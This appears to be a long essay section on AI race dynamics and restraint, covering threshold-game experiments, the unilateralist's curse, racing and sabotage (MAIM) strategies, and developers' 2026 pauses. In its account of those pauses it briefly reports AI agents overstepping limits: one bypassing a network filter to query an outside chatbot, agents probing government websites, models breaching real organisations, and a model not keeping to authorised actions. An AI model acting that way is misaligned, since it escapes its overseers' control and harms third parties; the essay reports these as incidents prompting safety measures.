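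The players in these games knew the odds. Dannenberg and her co-authors came closer to deep uncertainty in their 2011 experiment, which used groups of six and a threshold between €0 and €240. In one version, a participant went to another room and distributed 50 balls over a blank grid however they liked, without knowing why. The grid determined the odds of each threshold, which neither the players nor the experimenters knew. Every group succeeded when the threshold was known. Contributions were generally lower when it was uncertain, and particularly low and erratic when the odds were also unknown. Groups did better if their members showed early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

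Dannenberg and colleagues cite other experiments in which moderate uncertainty helped, or in which uncertainty raised contributions towards a sufficiently valuable good. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold is worse for cooperation than a known one, but better than none. Warning people about a dangerous threshold can therefore help them cooperate even when nobody knows where it is.

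### What the laboratory leaves out

A student who stands to lose €15 may not behave like a company or government that stands to lose everything. Players in the chip game also decided only once, all at the same time. Frontier developers can watch each other and respond, and that ability sustained restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms.

The players could also exchange only numbers. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment in which groups did better when members could communicate their mood and expectations, although this had no effect on determined free riders. Diplomats and chief executives can tell each other much more than the players in either experiment could.

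In other respects, cooperation was easier in the laboratory than it is in the real world. All the players in the chip game had the same stakes, and nobody gained a lasting advantage over a player who contributed more, whereas an AI developer may gain one over a rival that holds back. The success rates are therefore not reliable forecasts for AI, but they differed greatly between the two kinds of uncertainty, as the theory predicts.

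### A model in which uncertainty helps

Bramoullé and Treich (2007), in *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, each country gains from its own pollution and suffers from everyone's, but nobody knows how harmful pollution is. More pollution raises the average damage and widens the gap between good and bad outcomes. Because the countries are risk-averse, each pollutes less than it would if it knew the damage would be average. It does so to protect itself, but the others benefit too, and all may end up better off than without the uncertainty. If the worst case becomes rarer but more severe, while the average damage stays the same, they pollute even less.

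The two results are compatible. In the chip game, a known threshold gave each player a strong reason to contribute, and uncertainty about the threshold removed that reason. In Bramoullé and Treich's model, damage rises smoothly with pollution and there is no threshold, so uncertainty has no such reason to remove.

Their result would be good news for AI if developers resembled these countries, but there are several reasons for doubt.

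Risk aversion may not affect behaviour much. Most students in the 2012 experiment were risk-averse, but Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that this influenced how much the students contributed.

A country in the model also reduces its own risk when it pollutes less. Bramoullé and Treich find that uncertainty would not change a country's behaviour if the uncertain harm would be the same whatever the country did. A developer that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway is in nearly the same position.

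The countries must also be about equally uncertain. Suppose one of two countries knows what damage it will suffer, while the other faces uncertain damage with the same average. The uncertain country ends up not polluting at all, and the other pollutes as much as both would have without uncertainty. Similarly, if one AI developer feels sure of the risks and another does not, the second developer's caution may let the first take more risks.

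Even where uncertainty reduces the harm, it may make a treaty less likely, because countries that already restrain themselves somewhat have less to gain from one.

### Whether AI has a threshold of this kind

In the climate games, players' contributions add up, but a single AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, a known threshold would deter developers even more strongly, because none of them could gain by crossing it. If they didn't know where the threshold was, they could still be tempted to go far enough to cross it.

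Suppose a developer can improve its system in 100 steps, exactly one of which will cause a catastrophe that costs each of ten developers 1,000. Every step is equally likely to be the fatal one, and each safe step earns the developer about 40. The first step has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is an expected cost to the developer of 10, so the developer takes it. Each safe step leaves fewer that could be the fatal one, so the next is slightly more dangerous. If 25 steps remain and no catastrophe has happened, the developer stops, because the next step has a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe and an expected cost of 40. Before the first step, the chance that a developer following this rule will cause the catastrophe is 75 per cent.

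The developer would have stopped just before the fatal step if it had known which one that was. If all ten had decided together, they would have refused even the first step, which has an expected loss of 100 for the group.

This depends heavily on how much the developer thinks it would lose. If that loss is 5,000 instead of 1,000, the first step has an expected loss of 50 and the developer never starts. An unknown threshold therefore does the most harm when developers count only their companies' losses, and much less when the people in charge fear for their own lives and take the danger seriously.

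The uncertainty about AI is also deeper than in the example, because nobody knows how many steps there are or whether any of them is fatal. After 50 safe steps, one developer may conclude that they are halfway to disaster and another that there was never any danger. Both conclusions are reasonable given what each developer believed at the start. A sceptic who regards AI as a normal technology will expect ordinary failures and no fatal threshold.

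If AI does have a threshold, research into the level of capability at which the danger begins could do a great deal to help developers agree, but perhaps only if the estimate is quite precise. In the experiments, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save a single group. Research into whether a catastrophe would kill a billion people or everyone may do little to help, because uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference to the players. With a known natural threshold, as Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Developers could also agree on a limit of their own, well short of any danger, but then they would have to enforce it.

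### The unilateralist's curse

Self-interest plays a part in all of these failures, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even among people who care only about the common good.

Suppose ten actors can each take a step that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

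1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65 per cent.

Each of the ten judges correctly nine times in ten, so none is reckless. But one mistaken optimist is enough to cause the harm, however careful the other nine are.

In the general model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, equally likely to be too high or too low, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead, but the chance that at least one of five actors does so is 58 per cent. Larger groups usually have a more accurate average estimate, but their highest estimate tends to be more exaggerated, and the step is taken whenever that highest estimate is positive.

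One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so before him. He reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Commercial motives make the curse worse. If each of the five actors also gained 0.5 from going first, it would go ahead whenever its estimate was above −0.5, and the chance that at least one went ahead would rise from 58 to 84 per cent.

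### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning. This may resolve the disagreement, but sometimes the information is itself dangerous, and people often still disagree after a full discussion.

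Actors can also correct their own estimates. An actor's decision to go ahead matters only if nobody else would, so its estimate is probably the highest and therefore probably too high. Suppose an actor starts out thinking the step has an even chance of being safe, and everyone judges correctly nine times in ten. If the actor then judges the step safe and two others independently judge it dangerous, the chance that it is safe is only 10 per cent. An actor that cannot see the others' judgments can demand stronger evidence before going ahead. To keep the group's chance of a mistake at 10 per cent, each of the ten actors would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 1 per cent. A developer with several peers therefore has a reason for caution that a single authority would not have.

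Finally, the actors can keep their opinions but defer to the group when they act. They might obey an existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though it is unlikely to be adopted. If each of the ten actors has a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one wrongly takes the dangerous step is 65 per cent. Requiring one other actor to agree would lower that to 26 per cent, and requiring a majority would lower it to about 1 in 7,000.

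One objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such people better than their failures, and that a wider public might have voted to support Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset that deference in a way it no longer does in modern science. They concede that the principle of conformity would do harm wherever a group is already too reluctant to act.

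This objection seems weaker for steps that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but it has some force for decisions to publish a warning or expose a company's unsafe practices, which are also unilateral.

Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those able to take the step can vote, the result leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the step was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a general problem, and it applies especially to AI. Frontier developers have already decided that building advanced systems is worth the risk, so a majority of them may share the error the vote is meant to correct. The millions of people the step would affect might vote differently.

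### How far the curse applies to AI

Several companies and states can take dangerous steps in AI development without the others' consent, as the curse requires. But the example assumes that the actors' errors are independent, which is no more realistic than it was for the risks of the five developers. If the actors always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 10 per cent instead of 65, but a vote would not reduce it further, because all ten would be wrong at once. Their errors are probably partly correlated, so both the curse and the benefit of voting are weaker than the simple formula suggests.

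The principle of conformity also assumes that actors want to do what is best for everyone. A better estimate of the danger would not change the decision of a developer that already knows a step is dangerous but expects to profit from it. The principle may still help developers that believe they are being careful, because it gives them a reason to doubt their own judgment when competent rivals have looked at similar evidence and held back. They would first have to find out why those rivals held back, since the reason may have been a lack of money or computing power.

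Deferring to the law works only among those the law covers. If every company obeys its own government, the governments face the same problem, which is that the most optimistic one decides for the rest.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, preventing agreement on restraint when any member of a group can block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. Suppose a treaty to pause AI development would be good for everyone but needs all ten actors to join. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that it fails is again 65 per cent. Letting the treaty take effect with nine members would lower that to 26 per cent, but an actor that stayed out could continue development.

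## When a rival's success is counted as the catastrophe

Some developers and governments accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and conclude that they should build it themselves. They reason as follows:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI even if this developer or state does not.
2. The result would be worse if the builder were careless or hostile.
3. Taking part makes that result less likely.
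4. So caution requires taking part.

This is a precautionary argument about a different catastrophe. Holding back could leave people at the mercy of a rival's AI, rather than defenceless against a pandemic as in the three-column table.

### Careless competitors and hostile states

Developers who care about safety often fear careless competitors, while governments fear hostile states. Amodei worries about both. He says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic tried to push other companies to compete on safety by building carefully and succeeding commercially, which he calls a "race to the top".

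In Washington the argument is mostly about China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2024 call by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. It also cites President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more cautious case in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, so he wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead", part of which it could later give up to make its AI safe.

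### Whether entry displaces the rival

Suppose a careless rival is certain to build advanced AI, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A careful developer could build it at a 5 per cent risk and would win the race half the time. If only the winner's system matters, entering lowers the total risk from 10 per cent to

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 per cent.

But competition may make both developers hurry. If that raises the careful developer's risk to 8 per cent and the rival's to 15, the total is

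0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 per cent,

and the careful developer has made a catastrophe more likely by trying to prevent one. Other responses give other totals.

| What happens when the careful developer enters | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival becomes more careful | 5% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Nobody hurries | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Only the rival hurries | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Both hurry | 8% | 15% | 11.5% |
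| Nobody hurries, but both finish and either system can cause a catastrophe | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |

The argument works if entry displaces the rival or leads it to take more care, but fails if entry speeds everyone up enough or merely adds a second dangerous system. Even if both developers hurry, a strong entrant still lowers the total risk if it wins more than about 71 per cent of the time.

The top row represents the race to the top. Amodei's own account gives it limited support, because he says Anthropic has had incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe. A careful developer should therefore be slow to assume that its own risk will stay at 5 per cent in a race.

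The example also assumes that the rival will build. Suppose instead that the rival builds with probability *b*, and that the careful developer always builds if it enters. The risk is then 10*b* per cent if the careful developer abstains and 7.5*b* + 5(1 − *b*) per cent if it enters. Even if nobody hurries, entering is safer only if *b* is above two-thirds.

That may be a fair assumption for a small company with many competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though few of the projects could have afforded to build frontier systems. The assumption is weaker for a market leader, whose work its rivals copy. It also leaves out timing. If the rival would have needed three more years on its own, and an entrant makes it finish in one, everyone loses two years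 of safety research.

### When both sides use the argument

Suppose developers A and B each put their own risk at 5 per cent and the other's at 10. Each enters to bring the total risk down from 10 per cent to 7.5, and each takes the other's entry as proof that somebody would have built the system anyway. They cannot both be right about who is more careful. If each really has a risk of 10 per cent, and competition raises it to 15, then two developers trying to reduce the danger have created a 15 per cent risk that would not exist if both had stayed out.

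An outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer believes the argument or uses it as an excuse. One rough test is whether it would stop if its rivals did, since its reason for building would be gone. Amodei partly passes this test. The Decoder reported that in an earlier essay he described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that excluded autocracies. In September 2026 he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and an equally cautious Chinese developer would have little reason to accept terms that kept China behind.

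### How bad a rival's victory would be

So far, the only catastrophe considered has been an accident. But a state may also count a rival's success as a catastrophe, even if the rival keeps its AI under perfect control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead. It regards the resulting Chinese military dominance as no better than loss of control, so it chooses the 10 per cent risk over the 20 per cent one and builds.

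This depends on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. Let extinction count as a loss of 1 and domination as a loss of *h*, and suppose that China would also lose control 10 per cent of the time. The expected loss from holding back is

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*h*) = 0.02 + 0.18*h*,

against 0.1 from building. The United States should build only if *h* is above about 0.44.

People have disagreed about *h* since the first atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which puts *h* close to zero. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a value above 1. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in an AI race will reason as the slogan does and tolerate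 a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

There are good reasons not to put *h* near zero. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, notes that it already runs a high-tech surveillance state, and writes, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but agree that lasting totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear, given how far superintelligence could extend coercion and manipulation. If no revolt could ever succeed, such a regime might be as irreversible as extinction, although people would still be alive and some might find their lives worth living. Carlsmith favours restraint but lists unwisely giving ground to authoritarian regimes among the ways restraint could do more harm than good.

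The chance that China builds superintelligence matters as much as *h*. If *h* is 0.5, the United States should build it only if it puts that chance above about 18 per cent. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that American technology companies do much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat and gain from it.

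The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, disagrees. According to Roussel and colleagues, it warns that the United States would hand China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. As evidence, it notes that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The lack of public signs that the Chinese government itself is racing is only mildly reassuring, because Beijing could quickly adopt such a plan.

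### The Manhattan Trap

The calculation above assumes that China's chance of building doesn't depend on what the United States does. Katzke and Futerman focus on how a rival would respond. They argue that racing is extremely dangerous if two assumptions behind the case for it are true: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first.

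A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the other side's data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- China might not understand what was at stake. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide the project. But so large a project would show up in energy use, construction and supply chains, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
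- China might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

The last of these is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead big enough to allow time for safety work is also big enough to alarm the state that is behind.

If AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more dangerous and more likely. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. Its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to give its owner such an advantage before others caught up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

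Even a controlled system could destroy what the race was meant to protect. The few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, and could more easily stage a coup. Amodei partly shares this worry. In the essay that Axios quotes, he ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table seems to give the second state's payoff first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, which is why they think monitoring doesn't have to be perfect.

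The low payoff for racing alone assumes that states want only to survive. A state that wanted to dominate might value racing alone at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, say that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance, which it might use to make the world more liberal and democratic. They also doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, because progress may be gradual and rivals could steal the model. If it would not, both the danger of war and the reason to race are smaller.

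States may also only partly understand the stakes. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A government could easily be worried enough to fund a large AI project but not to bomb a rival's. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument about war but not their argument about control, because an AI could escape its makers whatever foreign governments believed.

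### Sabotage as a precaution

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states stop a rival's project instead of trying to beat it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project. A rival's success and a rival's loss of control over its AI would both threaten a state's survival, so the state can act without knowing which to expect.

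The clearest trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible because frontier projects need huge data centres, which are hard to hide underground, and because most laboratories have lax security.

Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps and nobody knows which one should trigger an attack. Developers might conceal a project or spread it over many sites, and they could rebuild a data centre after a strike. The saboteur also risks retaliation. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

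Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, further object that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that the threat is useful even then, because it gives the state a reason to avoid the riskiest methods and to move money from research to protection. They add that most of the dangers their critics describe come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

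They have a point, since Katzke and Futerman predict similar attacks without assuming any such doctrine. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make attacks based on mistaken intelligence more common.

Sabotage would also have to pass Steel's consistency test. If a plausible path to catastrophe is enough to justify attacking a data centre, then a plausible path from that attack to nuclear war is enough to rule it out. A limited cyberattack on a project that has visibly begun recursive self-improvement is much easier to defend than a missile strike based on suspicion.

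### Slowing the rival or making it safer

A government can also slow a rival without attacking it. Euronews (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools to authoritarian states is "perhaps the most important single action we can take". Chhabra (2025), presenting Anthropic's position to the Senate, called access to this technology the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Suppose that such controls raise the careful developer's chance of winning in the earlier example from 50 to 80 per cent. The total risk is then 6 per cent if nobody hurries and 9.4 per cent if both do, so entering is safer than abstaining in either case.

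The benefit is larger if the leader spends the time it gains on safety. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy has instead combined slowing China with pushing American companies forward. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, because it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Controls may also help persuade China that it is in a race.

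If the main fear is loss of control, the rival has the same interest in preventing it, because an uncontrolled Chinese system would endanger China too. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend sharing solutions to alignment, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If the careful developer stayed out and its research halved the rival's risk, the total would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, lower than any total in the table. However, a developer without its own frontier models may be unable to do that research, which is probably the best reason for a careful company to keep building.

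Sharing a method that keeps AI obedient does not help prevent domination, and may make it easier, because the method works as well for a dictator as for anyone else. A state that mainly fears Chinese accidents should share it, but one that mainly fears Chinese power will want to keep it secret, and must then accept a higher risk of an accident that could kill its own people too.

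## What developers and governments have done about restraint

If competition makes it hard for developers to be cautious on their own, we would expect them to hold back rarely, briefly, and mostly when doing so also protects them. By December 2026, developers had made enough decisions to test this prediction.

The best-known appeal for restraint is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not. No pause followed. Because the letter asked developers to stop together, its failure is weak evidence about how a developer would fare if it held back alone. The companies' own policies are better evidence on that question.

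### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with that pledge.

1. Anthropic named capability thresholds, such as the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon.
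2. It tested whether each notably more capable model fell well short of them. If it could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.
3. A model past a threshold needed stronger safeguards. If Anthropic could not supply them or an adequate substitute, it would withdraw the model or delete it.
4. Until the required security was in place, Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable.

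Step 2 is precautionary, because doubt about a model counts against it. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The reasoning is the same as in the five-developer example, where one company's withdrawal left most of the risk in place.

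Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened. It now separates the measures it expects to take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

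Competition was one reason. Another, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A developer without rivals would have the same incentive if it judged its own models.

What remains of the pledge depends on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
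|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

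The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has doubled the pace of progress.

A developer that makes these promises is acting like a very demanding player in an assurance game. In the two-player example with a loss of 1,000, it was worth holding back if the rival was more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. Anthropic requires strong evidence about all its relevant competitors. If there were four, each 90 per cent likely to have adequate safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be only 66 per cent. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

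Uncertainty therefore now loosens Anthropic's obligations instead of tightening them, because the old policy required more caution when there was doubt about a model, and doubt about competitors now releases the company from its promise. The table also omits a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in such cases too, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it has not committed to it.

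### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI never made quite the same pledge, but its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires at each level of capability, has had a similar exception since April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception when it appeared.

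The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because it is easiest to meet when the race is most dangerous. If a rival's system is already very dangerous, a second one adds proportionately less risk, and if both would fail for the same reason, it may add almost none. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is a stronger constraint, but it lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard of care.

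By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating the company had given, but still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies had thus left themselves free to continue if their rivals did. Yet both held back more than once in the second half of 2026.

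OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Competitors carried on, and Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The pause covered only part of its work, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, the model with the Critical rating, on 3 September.

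OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September.

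OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it on 18 November as an example of a model held back for safety. But on 5 November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a different model, built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the calls for a slowdown.

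Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. But smaller-scale research continues, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

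### How much the pauses prove

These decisions refute the strongest form of the claim about competition, that it makes it impossible for any developer to stop while others continue. OpenAI stopped training its best models while Anthropic and Google released new ones. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but the company was evidently able to bear it.

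However, most of the pauses followed failures in the companies' own systems. After an incident, a company knows what to repair and has its own reasons to do so, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Such incidents resemble the setbacks in *To regulate or not*, which fall on the careless team itself, much more than they resemble a shared catastrophe or a danger that nobody has yet observed. A pause to repair a sandbox therefore doesn't show that a company would stop for years because experts disagree about the chance of extinction.

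Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of precaution, because no incident forced it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up half of it. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but the delay does not yet show what Anthropic would do if the work took a year and Google continued to release models.

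Another Anthropic decision gives a rough idea of how much competition limits restraint. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The difference may be partly because Anthropic is still experimenting with the idea, but it is also what one would expect from a company that would accept much more restraint if its rivals had to do the same.

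Some of the changes may outlast the pauses. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing use. Such measures slow a company slightly but continuously instead of stopping it for a few weeks, and they leave it less exposed than a pause would to rivals that don't adopt them. But they give less protection than a pause if the models can defeat them.

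Anthropic's argument for staying near the front is also open to some doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive explains how the "race to the top" works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that leading also speeds up the field, and that a company can have this influence, though less of it, without leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, so spreading them does not justify drawing others into a faster race. If Amodei is right that a company does not have to lead to influence others, a careful company that fell somewhat behind would lose less influence than the Responsible Scaling Policy implies.

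### The appeals for a common pace

People who build AI have increasingly asked for restraint that would also bind their competitors. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

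The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes before deciding whether to use them. It is easier to support than the 2023 letter because people who think a slowdown is premature can still want the means to carry one out. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which is the kind of knowledge players in an assurance game need.

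On 12 September Amodei proposed his three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as those at METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
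3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and by November evaluators had begun work at the company. The other steps by definition need partners. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety.

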